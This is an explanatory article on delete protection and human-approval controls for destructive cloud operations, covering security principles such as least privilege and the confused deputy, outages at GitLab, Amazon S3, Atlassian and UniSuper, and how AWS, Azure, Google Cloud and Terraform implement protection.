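# Delete protection and human-only privileges for destructive operations on critical infrastructure and data

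## Destructive operations and the principles for guarding them

Delete protection is a setting on a computing resource, such as a database or a server, that blocks its deletion until someone turns the setting off. A human-only operation is guarded more strictly, because the system blocks it unless a person who is proven to be present authorises it. Both controls exist because the people and programs that run computer systems have enough authority to ruin them, often with a single command. Engineers added many such controls after accidents in which a staff member, or a script written by staff, ran a valid command against the wrong target. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling tools, have recently begun to issue such commands too, often with the credentials of the people they work for.

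A destructive operation is a command that removes or disables data, a service or a safeguard and is hard or slow to reverse. How destructive it is depends on whether anyone can undo it, how long recovery takes, how much it affects, and how soon somebody would notice. Engineers call the third property the blast radius, meaning everything that one mistaken command or stolen credential can damage. These properties vary independently, so whether a command deletes anything is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Some commands can stop a business for an afternoon without deleting anything, while deleting a scratch file that has a copy elsewhere does almost no harm.

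### Restarts, permissions and encryption keys

On 27 May 2014, staff at Joyent, a cloud computing company, were upgrading the software on some newly installed servers when an operator mistyped the reboot command and listed every server in the data centre. The tool did not check its input well enough to require confirmation, and it rebooted them all at once, according to the company's post-mortem as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Fat Finger Flub Takes Down Cloud Computing Datacenter*. Virtualization Review's *Joyent explains cloud outage* (2014) reported that customers lost service for between 20 minutes and 2.5 hours, with 90 percent back within an hour. The company's own management interface took longer because staff had to recover by hand the components that keep records between requests. Joyent had designed those components to survive the failure of some of their copies, but the reboot took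 down all the copies together. A reboot is routine on one machine, and only the blast radius made this one a destructive operation.

Restarts during a repair can also do damage. On 12 June 2025, a change to a quota policy, a rule about how much customers may use, entered a database that Google replicates around the world, and Google's cloud services began returning errors. The faulty code had been live since 29 May, but only a policy change of that kind could trigger it and none had occurred during the rollout, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025). The programs that check requests against such policies then had to restart. In the larger regions, they restarted at the same time and overloaded the database they all depended on, because Google had not made each one wait a random, increasing time before retrying. Recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, according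 to a copy of the report on the status page of Ventrata, a Google customer.

Revoking a permission can look just like a deletion. Camunda, which hosts software for running business processes, lets customers encrypt their data with a key they control. Camunda's *Key state behavior* warns that if a customer revokes the permissions on that key, the customer's cluster of servers becomes inaccessible and may freeze. The data and the key still exist, so the recovery time depends largely on how long it takes to work out that a permission is the cause.

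If the customer permanently deletes the key, Camunda cannot recover the data. Encryption keys are perhaps the clearest case of a small object with a very large blast radius, and they do badly on all four properties. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a service that stores keys for its customers. According to the AWS manual, deleting a key there is irreversible and, with a few exceptions, makes everything encrypted under it unrecoverable. The service keeps no record of how much data a key has encrypted, so a person about to delete one cannot see there how much data would be lost. With public-private key pairs, the damage can grow after the deletion, because people who hold the public key can keep using it, without any warning, to encrypt messages that nobody will be able to read.

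The delay before anyone notices can be very long. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes how this happens with an encrypted disk. When a server attaches the disk, the stored key unlocks a second key, which the server's hardware holds for as long as the disk stays attached. If somebody then makes the stored key unusable, the disk keeps working, and the failure appears only when a server next tries to attach it. In June 2026 AWS pointed out that a disk in production (one that real users depend on) can run for months or years without using its stored key.

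This weakens several of the safeguards around key deletion. AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days and offers an alarm that goes off if anything tries to use the key during that time. Since 2026 it has also let customers block the deletion of any key used within a set period, such as the past 365 days. Both the alarm and the block depend on requests to use the key. A disk that has stayed attached for longer than the set period has made no such request in that time, so the block would not apply, and the alarm would not go off unless a server restarted during the waiting period. AWS also advises disabling a key first and watching for failures. This can be reversed, but an attached disk would keep working, so the test would not reveal that it depends on the key. AWS therefore also tells customers to check every key for dependent disks and backups, however long ago its last recorded use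 was.

### Control plane and data plane

Cloud platforms have two kinds of interface, and a destructive command can arrive through either. Customers use the control plane to create, change and delete resources such as databases and servers, and the data plane to read and write what is inside those resources. Launching a server or creating a storage bucket is a control plane action, while writing to a disk or putting a file in the bucket is a data plane action. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes.

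"Deleting the database" can therefore mean two different things. An engineer can use the control plane to delete the whole database server, or connect to the database through the data plane and erase every table in it. Delete protection on the server blocks only the control plane deletion, because erasing the tables leaves the server running. However, erasing the tables normally leaves the platform's automatic backups intact, while deleting the server may delete the backups too.

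Permissions are themselves a kind of resource. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role and attaching a policy to it as control plane actions. Someone with broad authority over the control plane can therefore delete a protected resource by first changing whatever protects it.

### One request to delete a database

AWS's Relational Database Service runs databases for customers. A request to delete one passes through several stages, and each stops a different kind of mistake.

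The platform first authenticates the caller and then checks whether the caller has permission, in the order AWS gives. Authentication stops callers who have no valid credential, but it lets through anyone who has one, including a thief with an employee's token (a secret string that lets a program act with a given set of permissions) and any program that the employee has started.

The platform then checks permissions. It assembles what AWS's *Processing the request context* calls the request context, which covers who is calling, what action they want, on which resource, and under what conditions, such as the time of day or the network address. It compares this context with the written policies. In the manual's example, a policy allows callers to create one particular storage bucket if they carry the tag of department 123. A caller from department 321 fails the check, and so does a caller from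 department 123 who tries to delete the bucket. A rule that explicitly denies an action overrides every rule that allows it. These checks work well for stopping people who should not be deleting databases.

A permission check establishes who is calling, but not whether the caller meant to delete this target, so it doesn't prevent mistakes by people who are authorized to delete. Suppose an engineer who manages both the test and production databases means to delete the test database but types the production database's name. Every field in the request context is the same as in a deliberate deletion of production. Conditions can help a little. For example, a policy may require the caller to have logged in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, but this is evidence that a person signed in, and provides little evidence that they meant to choose this database. The rest of the subject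 concerns this limitation of permission checks.

Delete protection is the first stage that addresses the difficulty. When it is on, the platform refuses delete requests even from callers with full permission, which stops a stray script or a command pasted into the wrong window. However, a caller who is allowed to change the database's settings can switch the protection off and repeat the request. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, people using the web console must also type "delete me" into a box. The phrase is the same for every database, so typing it shows that the caller wants to delete a database, but not which one. The manual's command-line procedure does not include this step.

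The next safeguard is soft delete, where a platform offers it. The platform hides a deleted resource for a fixed period, during which someone can restore it, and then erases it. A missing database still causes an outage, but its data can be saved if someone notices in time. Soft delete doesn't help when the loss is discovered too late, as can happen with an archive that nobody opens until the end of the financial year. AWS promises less than soft delete for databases. Its manual tells customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion and says that recovery "might be possible for up to six days".

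Backups, the last stage, do not prevent deletion either, but they limit the loss to whatever changed since the last copy. However, the caller chooses in the delete request whether to take a final snapshot (a complete copy at that moment) and whether to keep the automatic backups. If the caller declines to keep them, AWS permanently deletes those in the same region, but it retains copies in other regions and any snapshots that staff took manually. A caller with the right permission can also delete the surviving backups later, by a similar procedure that AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* describes. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the platform will delete a database in a failed state only if the caller skips the final snapshot, so an engineer removing a broken database in an emergency cannot take that copy, even though this is probably when it is needed most.

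A caller with broad permissions can get through all these stages alone by logging in, passing the check, turning off the protection, declining the backups and then deleting the remaining snapshots. The number of stages matters less than whether different people or credentials control them.

### Least privilege, two keys and two people

That idea is much older than cloud computing. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for multi-user systems, and two of them underlie nearly all later safeguards against destructive operations.

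Least privilege holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. The first reason the paper gives is that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error" (the blast radius, in present terms), although people often treat the principle as a defence against intruders. It also shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. However, some people's jobs require deleting databases, and least privilege cannot reduce the risk further once they hold only the permissions they need.

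Separation of privilege is the principle that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key, an observation that Saltzer and Schroeder credit to Roger Needham in 1973. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people each give the correct command. When different people, programs or organisations hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder also mention a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree, which is close to what cloud platforms now offer as multi-party approval.

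By this standard, delete protection that the caller can switch off is weak, because the same person can issue both of the commands it requires. It becomes a two-key lock if someone else holds the permission to switch it off. Saltzer and Schroeder would probably not have called the weak version protection, since their definition excludes features that only prevent mistakes, and they warn against claiming that a system with such features is secure. Their warning is fair when the threat is a deliberate attacker, but preventing mistakes is still useful when the threat is a tired engineer, and having to enter a second command may be enough to make the engineer look again. It is much less clear that it would have the same effect on a script, or on any other program that responds to a refusal by trying the next command.

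The same paper's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which lets a person judge whether the access is needed. The term never caught on, but a requirement that a human approve dangerous commands is a prescript.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that military systems mainly guard against disclosure, whereas companies worry more about fraud and error in their records. Companies had long addressed this through what Clark and Wilson called separation of duty, which divides an operation into parts and requires a different person for each. In their purchasing example, different employees authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise payment, because an employee who did all four could pay for goods that never came. They also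 proposed that anyone who certifies a procedure as sound should not be allowed to run it.

Separation of duty overlaps with the two-key rule but is stricter because it requires a second person. A single administrator with a password and a hardware token satisfies a two-key rule and still makes every decision alone. Under separation of duty, someone else is involved who may ask why the production database is on the list. Clark and Wilson conceded that separation of duty fails when employees collude. For accidental deletions, the more likely failure is that the second person approves without looking.

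### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what happens when a program holds authority from more than one source, which neither paper above quite does. It uses what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Staff later modified the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the language and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write to that directory, so staff gave the compiler a licence to write files there. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user learned the name of this file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for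 SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

No check malfunctioned, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when someone granted the licence, in a different part of the system and for an unrelated purpose. Hardy considers and rejects the obvious patches. The compiler cannot refuse all files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there, and it cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because some users may legitimately write to that directory. Banning the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban for each new one. Meanwhile, the operating system's rule for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down had fourteen logical "ands" and "ors".

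He concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence for its home directory, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program led by a trick or a mistake to use authority that it holds for another purpose. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or state which authority it was invoking. The request to open BILL would have failed under the user's authority. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed guarding.

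Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and prove the right to use it. The compiler holds a ticket for STAT, and the user gives it another for the debugging file. A user who has no ticket for BILL cannot pass it as the debugging file just by naming it.

Most cloud platforms work more like Tymshare's original system. A program runs with a token that covers many resources. It receives the name of a target as text, from a configuration file or a person's request, and passes it to the platform, which checks whether the token covers that target. If Hardy is right, lists of forbidden names will always lag behind the systems they describe, and it is better to give the program authority over only the intended target.

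Even capabilities do not remove the problem entirely, because someone who holds them for both the test and production databases can still use the wrong one. The Joyent operator was authorized to reboot any server in the building, so this was not a confused deputy problem. A tool with authority over only the new servers would have refused the mistyped command, but someone would have had to specify those servers before the upgrade began.

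## Outages caused by authorised commands, 2017 to 2024

Four well-documented outages between 2017 and 2024 began with commands or settings that passed every permission check. None involved an attacker. The companies published accounts with far more detail than outsiders could have gathered, though they had some reason to describe their own failures favourably.

### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab hosts software code and the discussions around it. In early 2017, its website's database ran on a main server, db1, and every change was continuously copied to a standby server, db2. On the evening of 31 January, the load on the database rose so much that the copying fell behind and stopped. Part of the load came from spam, and part came from a background job that was mistakenly deleting a GitLab employee's account after a troll had reported the employee for abuse.

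To restart the copying, engineers had to empty the data directory on db2 and run a program to fetch a fresh copy from db1. They emptied the directory, but the program hung without explanation. It was waiting for db1 to start sending data, which is normal, but GitLab had not documented this in its instructions. At about 23:30 UTC, one engineer guessed that earlier attempts had left files behind and decided to delete the directory again, but he ran the command on db1 instead of db2. According to GitLab's first report on the incident (2017), he noticed the mistake after a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained. He had said earlier that he was about to stop work because it was getting late.

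The command was correct for db2, but the engineer ran it on db1, a server whose name differs by one character. Nothing on the server checked whether the directory belonged to a database in use, and the command prompts did not make it obvious which server an engineer was on.

The standby database was already empty, and the engineers then found that they had no normal backup to restore. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why. A daily job was supposed to export the database, but it stopped with an error because it used an older version of the export program than the database required. The receiving mail server rejected the emails reporting the error because they lacked a signature. Staff had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because they assumed the other backups were enough.

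GitLab was left with the snapshots it used to fill its staging environment, a test copy of the site. The latest scheduled one was almost 24 hours old, but the engineer who later deleted the directory had happened to take another by hand about six hours before the deletion, for an unrelated test. GitLab therefore lost only the changes made since 17:20 UTC, which included roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code itself was stored elsewhere and survived. The site was down for about 18 hours, mainly because the cheap staging disks were slow to copy from.

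GitLab planned clearer command prompts, hourly snapshots, backup monitoring and automatic restore tests. It also decided to appoint an owner for data durability, because nobody had been responsible for testing the backups. It chose not to focus on restricting what engineers could run, arguing that a safer delete command would protect against one kind of accident but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. That argument supports having working backups, but it is a weak reason to omit a simple extra check on the main database.

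GitLab later added a standby that applies every change eight hours late. An ordinary standby doesn't protect against a mistaken deletion because it repeats the deletion almost immediately. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes a case in which a user deleted a label that many records depended on. Staff paused the delayed standby, ran it forward to just before the deletion, and copied the missing records back within 90 minutes. Fetching a full backup would have taken about five hours before they could begin restoring the data. The method works only if somebody notices the loss within eight hours. GitLab's current backup policy therefore also requires a full database backup every hour, alerts when one is missing, and regular trial restorations.

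### Amazon S3, February 2017

Four weeks after GitLab's outage, a mistyped input disabled S3, the AWS service that stores files for many websites and for other AWS services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports that an authorised staff member was investigating a slow billing system and following an established procedure. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time on 28 February, they ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem used in billing, but one input was wrong and the tool removed more servers than intended.

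Those servers supported two other subsystems, index and placement. The index subsystem records where every object in the region is stored, and S3 cannot read, list or delete anything without it. The placement subsystem decides where new objects go and depends on the index. S3 can usually lose considerable capacity without customers noticing, but this time it lost so much at once that both subsystems needed a full restart.

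AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since. Restarting them and checking that the records were intact took longer than the company expected. Customers could begin reading files again at 12:26 p.m., and storing new ones worked normally from 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. The failure also stopped customers from launching new servers in the region. For two hours AWS could not update its status page properly, because the editing tool depended on S3. AWS's account mentions no loss of stored data.

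A restart can therefore be a destructive operation even if every file survives, because it disables a service and may be slow to reverse. A machine normally comes back after a restart, but a large service's recovery time depends on how much each part must load and check, and on whether the parts can start while the others are down. A restart that took ten minutes when the service was small may take hours after years of growth, and operators won't know how long it takes unless they practise it. In the Joyent and Google outages too, many components restarted together and could not rely on healthy ones. A sensible control therefore limits how many servers go down together but leaves the command available.

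AWS added two such controls to its tool. The first is a minimum-capacity check, which blocks any removal that would leave a subsystem with less capacity than it needs. If an index has 100 servers and needs 70, a request to remove 5 would succeed and a request to remove 40 would fail. A series of smaller removals would also be blocked once only 70 servers remained, provided the tool counts the remaining servers each time. The check applies regardless of who sent the request or what they intended, but somebody has to set the minimum correctly and raise it as the service grows.

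The second is a rate limit, which caps how fast the tool can remove capacity. It partly compensates for a minimum set too low, because signs of trouble can appear while most of the servers are still running. But a mistaken command will still remove too much capacity unless a person or an alarm stops it. AWS also brought forward work to divide the index into smaller parts, so that staff could restart each one faster and test the procedure beforehand.

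*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a safety service that Google's critical systems should check with before they change production. It can block requests to stop a service that is still receiving user traffic, or to reboot a large part of the company's machines at once. It also coordinates requests from separate systems, because two tools could each stay within their own limits and together take down too much.

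The two engineers, who worked at Google, illustrate the need for this with a calculation. If each person with dangerous access has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1.4 percent for 14 people and over 75 percent for 1,400. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the formula treats mistakes as independent, but it shows why asking staff to be careful works less well as a company grows.

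Google estimated that about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated could have been prevented or made less severe by its wider programme, which requires changes to production to go through automation, software checks or a logged emergency route. Staff classified a sample of incident reports and extrapolated from it. The figure depends on their judgements about what would have happened otherwise, so I would treat it as a rough guide.

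### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian sells software for tracking work. Each customer has one or more "sites", which contain its products, data and user accounts. In 2022 the company wanted to remove an old app called Insight from customers' sites because it had built the same features into another product. Its script for removing the app took a list of identifiers.

According to Atlassian (2022), the team that requested the app's removal supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without warning whether it was an app or a site.

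The mistake got past three precautions. Colleagues who reviewed the script focused on which interface it called and how, and did not look up what the identifiers referred to. A test in staging could not have revealed the problem because those identifiers did not exist there. Atlassian also ran the script on 30 production sites first, which succeeded because staff had collected the correct identifiers for those sites before the miscommunication. That trial did not test the list for the next run, which contained the fault.

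On 5 April the script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard process. A customer complained eight minutes after the script started, but staff did not connect the complaint to the script until 52 minutes after it finished. The script had also deleted contact details and the site addresses that customers needed to request support, so most could not use the normal form.

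Atlassian had backups, including immutable copies, which nobody can change or delete before a set date. It knew how to restore one site but had no quick way to restore hundreds. It could not return whole databases to an earlier state without also undoing recent changes by customers whose sites were still running.

Atlassian's first method for restoring the deleted sites was to create a new site for each one and then restore its data, which took about 70 steps. Each new site had new identifiers, so staff had to replace the old ones wherever they appeared in other records. This method would have taken three weeks. On 9 April, staff proposed re-creating the deleted records under their old identifiers, which eliminated over half of the steps. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Atlassian reported that each customer lost no more than five minutes' work,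 so nearly all the harm came from the time customers spent without their sites.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites and committed to soft delete for all customer data. It also promised to try each new kind of deletion on its own sites first and to test the rollback before starting. By August, it had reduced the number of services that could delete sites (Atlassian, 2022). In November, it described a planned feature that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, during which the customer could ask for it back (Atlassian, 2022).

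### Google Cloud and UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, ran hundreds of virtual machines in a private cloud, a set of computing resources that Google hosted for it. Google's operators had set up the private cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the system defaulted to a one-year term, after which it would delete the private cloud automatically. The operators had followed Google's procedures, and the effect of the blank field was unknown at the time.

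The platform deleted UniSuper's private cloud when the year ended. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper received no warning because it had not requested this one. *Planning for the unplannable* (Wright, 2025) reports that UniSuper's first alerts came at 2 a.m. on 1 May 2024. They arrived promptly because the fund ran its alerting system with a different provider.

This is the least obvious case of an authorised command. The operators had permission to create the private cloud, but didn't know that they were also scheduling its deletion. Google replaced the tool with an automated process in late 2023, but the private cloud already created with the tool still had its expiry date.

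Google's account of its automation describes an earlier, similar incident. Engineers had configured a storage cluster not to use the first disk in each machine. A year later, an automated process took an unused first disk to mean that a machine held no data, and it wiped the whole cluster. The data survived because Google had other live copies. In both incidents, software deleted data because something was absent. It would have been safer to require an explicit expiry date or a statement that the machine was empty.

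In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two geographies and that the deletion reached both. Google later described one private cloud spread across two zones of a single region. In either case, the duplication protected UniSuper against a failure at one location but not against the deletion of the subscription that covered both. According to UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024), members could log in again on 9 May and make transactions online on 13 May, and all member services were back by 15 May.

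The accounts differ on which backups made the recovery possible. The joint statement says that copies with another provider limited the loss of data. Google says that backups in its own storage in the same region survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) claims that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without an outside backup, which Google's account contradicts. UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) says that no member data was lost and that an audit found its backups across several clouds were crucial to a quick restoration. Both sets of copies probably helped, but the published accounts do not show how much each contributed.

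A copy held outside the provider would matter more if the provider cut off a whole account. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, another cloud company, and took Railway's service offline. The Pragmatic Engineer republished its article afterwards.

Google checked its other private clouds for the same problem and corrected the behaviour that scheduled them for deletion. It also said that its services have soft delete, advance notice and human involvement "as appropriate". Google explained why UniSuper received no notice, but not why soft delete failed to save the private cloud.

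### Which controls would have helped

In all four cases, recovery was slow partly because nobody had practised it at the necessary scale. GitLab had not tested its backups, AWS had not restarted the index in years, and Atlassian could restore one site but not hundreds. UniSuper had rehearsed other disasters, but not the loss of its main provider.

None of the companies could repeat its outage with a different control in place, so the answers below are judgements from their accounts.

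| Outage | Delete protection | Second approver | Soft delete | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | No | Uncertain | Would have saved the data | No |
| Amazon S3 | No | Uncertain | No | Probably, if someone was watching |
| Atlassian | Probably | A review had already failed | Would have shortened the outage | Would have reduced the damage |
| UniSuper | Uncertain | Probably, but only just before the deletion | Probably | No |

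Delete protection would have helped Atlassian most. Engineers writing a script to remove an app would have had no reason to make it turn off site protection, so the script would have failed on the first site, assuming the deletion interface enforced the setting. The GitLab engineer deleted files from inside a server, where a setting that protects the server itself has no effect. In the S3 case, removing servers was ordinary maintenance, so the procedure would have included a way to bypass any such protection. Whether delete protection would have helped UniSuper depends on whether a setting chosen by the customer would have blocked Google's automatic expiry, which Google's account does not address.

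The value of a second approver depends on what that person sees. At GitLab, a colleague asked to approve "delete the data directory on the standby" would have agreed, because the plan was right. If shown the command and the server name, the colleague might have caught the error, though it was late at night and the server names were nearly identical. Similarly, an approver at AWS might have caught the mistyped input if shown the command as entered. Atlassian's reviewers saw the wrong identifiers but would have had to look them up to notice the error. At Google, an approver in 2023 would have seen a blank field that nobody knew was dangerous. An approver in 2024 who learned that the platform was about to delete a pension fund's live systems would very likely have objected.

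Soft delete helps most consistently when a command removes data, because it works even if everyone involved has misunderstood the command. It would not have helped in the S3 outage, where there was no deleted data to restore. GitLab's engineer could have achieved a crude version by renaming the directory instead of deleting it, if the disk had room for a second copy. Atlassian's faster recovery method was in effect an improvised undelete, and one prepared in advance could have avoided much of the two-week wait.

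Rate limits work when damage spreads across many targets. They could have done little for GitLab or UniSuper, each of which lost one very valuable resource. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute on average, so it had probably deleted around 300 by the time the first customer complained. Limited to 30 sites an hour, it would have deleted fewer than 40 in the 75 minutes staff took to identify the cause. But with so few sites missing, the first complaint might have come later.

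## Delete protection in cloud platforms and how it became a default

The large cloud platforms all offer the kind of delete protection that would probably have stopped Atlassian's script. Their settings differ in which requests they block, who can switch them off, and whether new resources are protected by default.

### Servers, databases and stacks on AWS

AWS calls deleting a rented virtual server "termination". According to AWS's *Methods for terminating an instance*, termination is permanent. It erases the server's temporary local storage and any attached disks that the customer has set to be deleted with the server.

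If a customer turns on termination protection, AWS rejects requests to terminate that server, whether they come from the web console or from a program. AWS's *Change instance termination protection* lists several exceptions. If the customer has set the server to terminate on shutdown, someone logged in to it can terminate it by shutting it down from inside. Auto Scaling, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, can terminate a protected server that is unhealthy or no longer needed. AWS can also terminate one in a scheduled event. A related setting, stop protection, blocks requests to stop or terminate a server, but AWS lists mostly the same exceptions.

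A request to terminate several servers can partly succeed. AWS gives an example with four servers, two in each of two availability zones (separate locations within a region), and only one is protected. A request to terminate all four reports a failure, but AWS still terminates both servers in the zone that has no protected server. Both servers in the other zone survive, including the unprotected one. An operator who sees only the failure message might think that no servers were terminated.

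AWS extended deletion protection to its Relational Database Service (RDS) in September 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the console, the command-line tool and the programming interface (API) all enforce the setting. Turning it off causes no outage, as AWS notes, so the database's users would not notice the change.

In Aurora, AWS's own database engine, deletion protection applies to a cluster, a group of database servers that share the same data. AWS's *CreateDBInstance* says that callers can still delete individual servers in a protected cluster, but the 2018 announcement says that deleting the last one returns an error. A mistaken script could therefore leave the data intact but delete the spare servers that keep the database running through a failure.

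Customers can also protect a stack, a group of resources that AWS's CloudFormation service creates from a template. Protection blocks deletion of the whole stack but not updates to it, so an update that removes a database from the template can delete that database.

### Azure's locks

Microsoft Azure keeps its locks separate from the settings of the resource. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two types. A CanNotDelete lock lets authorised users read and change a resource but not delete it. A ReadOnly lock also stops them from changing it.

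An Azure administrator can lock one resource, a group of related resources, or a whole subscription, which is the container for a customer's resources and billing. Everything inside a locked group or subscription inherits the lock, including resources added later. If one resource in a group has a CanNotDelete lock, Azure rejects a request to delete the group and deletes nothing, whereas AWS allows a deletion request to succeed partially.

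Removing a lock requires a separate permission, which the Owner and User Access Administrator roles include. An engineer can therefore be allowed to delete databases but not to unlock them. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule, as long as the company doesn't make every engineer an Owner.

Azure locks apply only to the control plane. A ReadOnly lock on a database server does not stop anyone from deleting the rows in its databases. Azure also has two operations for deleting a file share (a folder that several machines use over a network), one in the control plane and one in the data plane. A lock blocks only the first, so a tool that uses the second can still delete the share and its files.

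Locks also have side effects that give people reasons to remove them. Administrators cannot start or restart a virtual machine in a resource group with a ReadOnly lock, because Azure treats those requests like changes. A CanNotDelete lock on the resource group that Azure's backup service creates makes backups fail, because the service keeps at most 18 restore points and can no longer delete old ones. A CanNotDelete lock also prevents administrators from removing people's permissions on the locked resource, which is a problem when they need to shut out a stolen account.

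### Google Cloud's servers, databases and projects

According to Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion*, anyone with permission to create servers can also remove delete protection from one. A script with permission to launch test machines may therefore be able to unprotect a production server in the same project (Google Cloud's container for a customer's resources). Customers cannot protect servers that Google Cloud creates and replaces automatically as part of a managed group.

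In Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, any account with permission to update a database can turn off its delete protection. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* says that the protection does not prevent anyone from stopping or restarting the database, or from deleting its backups. It also does not prevent Google Cloud from suspending a database over a billing problem and then deleting it. In Filestore, Google Cloud's service for storing shared files, delete protection blocks the deletion of the file server but not of the files on it.

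With both the billing exception and AWS's exception for scheduled events, the setting blocks the customer's own requests but not the provider's actions. This makes it less likely that a setting under UniSuper's control would have blocked the automatic expiry in the UniSuper outage, but the evidence is not conclusive because UniSuper's private cloud was a different product.

Protection on a Cloud SQL database also fails if someone deletes the project that contains it. To prevent this, an administrator can attach a separate control, called a lien, to the project. Google Cloud then rejects requests to delete the project until someone with permission to change liens removes the lien. A lien does not prevent the deletion of individual resources inside the project, so a customer who wants to protect both the project and its databases needs both controls.

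### Terraform's prevent_destroy

Many companies describe their cloud resources in text files and use Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, to make the platform match. Terraform compares the files with its record of what exists, draws up a plan and carries it out. If someone edits a setting that the platform cannot change on a running resource, Terraform destroys the resource and creates a new one, so an edit that looks minor can delete a database.

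Terraform's prevent_destroy rule exists mainly for this situation. An engineer adds it to a resource's description in the file, and Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy that resource. But anyone who can edit the file can remove the rule, and the rule doesn't prevent deletions through the web console or another tool.

The rule protects against unintended replacement, but it also has a less obvious gap. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform does not store the rule in its record of existing resources. If an engineer removes the database's whole description from the file, even by mistake, the rule disappears with it, and Terraform deletes the database the next time it runs. HashiCorp provides a separate option, `destroy = false`, for people who want Terraform to stop managing a resource without deleting it.

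HashiCorp advises using prevent_destroy sparingly, because it makes some changes impossible and blocks the command that removes a whole environment, which teams that build temporary test environments use constantly. These teams cannot easily limit the rule to production, because Terraform accepts only a fixed true or false for it, not a variable. A team that builds test and production from the same files must maintain a separate copy for production or do without the rule. The platform's own delete protection is usually a better choice, since a team can set it differently for each environment and it also covers requests from outside Terraform.

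### Deletion with a delay

Soft delete and other delays can protect resources in cases where a lock does not. For instance, Azure's locks do not prevent a customer from cancelling the whole subscription. When that happens, Azure deactivates the resources and erases them only after a waiting period.

Railway's soft delete now gives customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion. That is probably enough for a live database, whose users would complain within minutes, but it may be too short for records that staff consult once a quarter. Soft delete also loses most of its benefit if a caller can end the period early, so a company worried about this needs immutable copies as well.

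The usual objection to long delays is the cost of storage. If a team deletes *D* gigabytes a day and the platform keeps deleted data for *W* days, it stores *D* × *W* gigabytes of deleted data at any time. With a seven-day delay, a test system that creates and deletes a 500-gigabyte database every day would carry 3,500 gigabytes of unwanted copies. A production database adds nothing to this cost unless someone deletes it. Storage cost is therefore a good reason for short delays on temporary systems but a poor reason to go without a delay in production. Still, AWS charges for retained backups and snapshots until someone deletes them, so a person who wants to save money has a reason to decline them in the delete request.

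Encryption keys take up almost no space, so a platform can easily delay the deletion of every key. The caller cannot skip AWS's waiting period, but someone who wanted to do damage would choose the minimum of seven days. The key does not work during the waiting period, so the delay prevents permanent loss but not an outage.

Some companies go further and forbid requests to delete a key. *KMS Key Protection*, by the cloud security company Tamnoon, describes an organisation-wide policy that stops people from disabling a key or scheduling its deletion. The ban on disabling also stops anyone covered by the policy from following AWS's recommendation to disable a key as a trial before deleting it.

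### Which resources start out protected

If delete protection is off by default, many resources that need it will lack it because people forget to turn it on. When AWS launched deletion protection for databases in 2018, it turned the setting on by default for customers who chose the "production" option in the web console. AWS's current manual describes it as on by default for databases created in the console and doesn't mention the "production" option. The setting is off by default for databases that a program creates through the API.

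| Resource | Created in the web console | Created through the API |
|---|---|---|
| AWS server | Off | Off |
| AWS RDS database | On | Off |
| Google Cloud server | Off | Off |
| Google Cloud SQL database | On | Off |
| Google Filestore file server | Off | Off |
| Azure resource | No lock unless inherited | No lock unless inherited |

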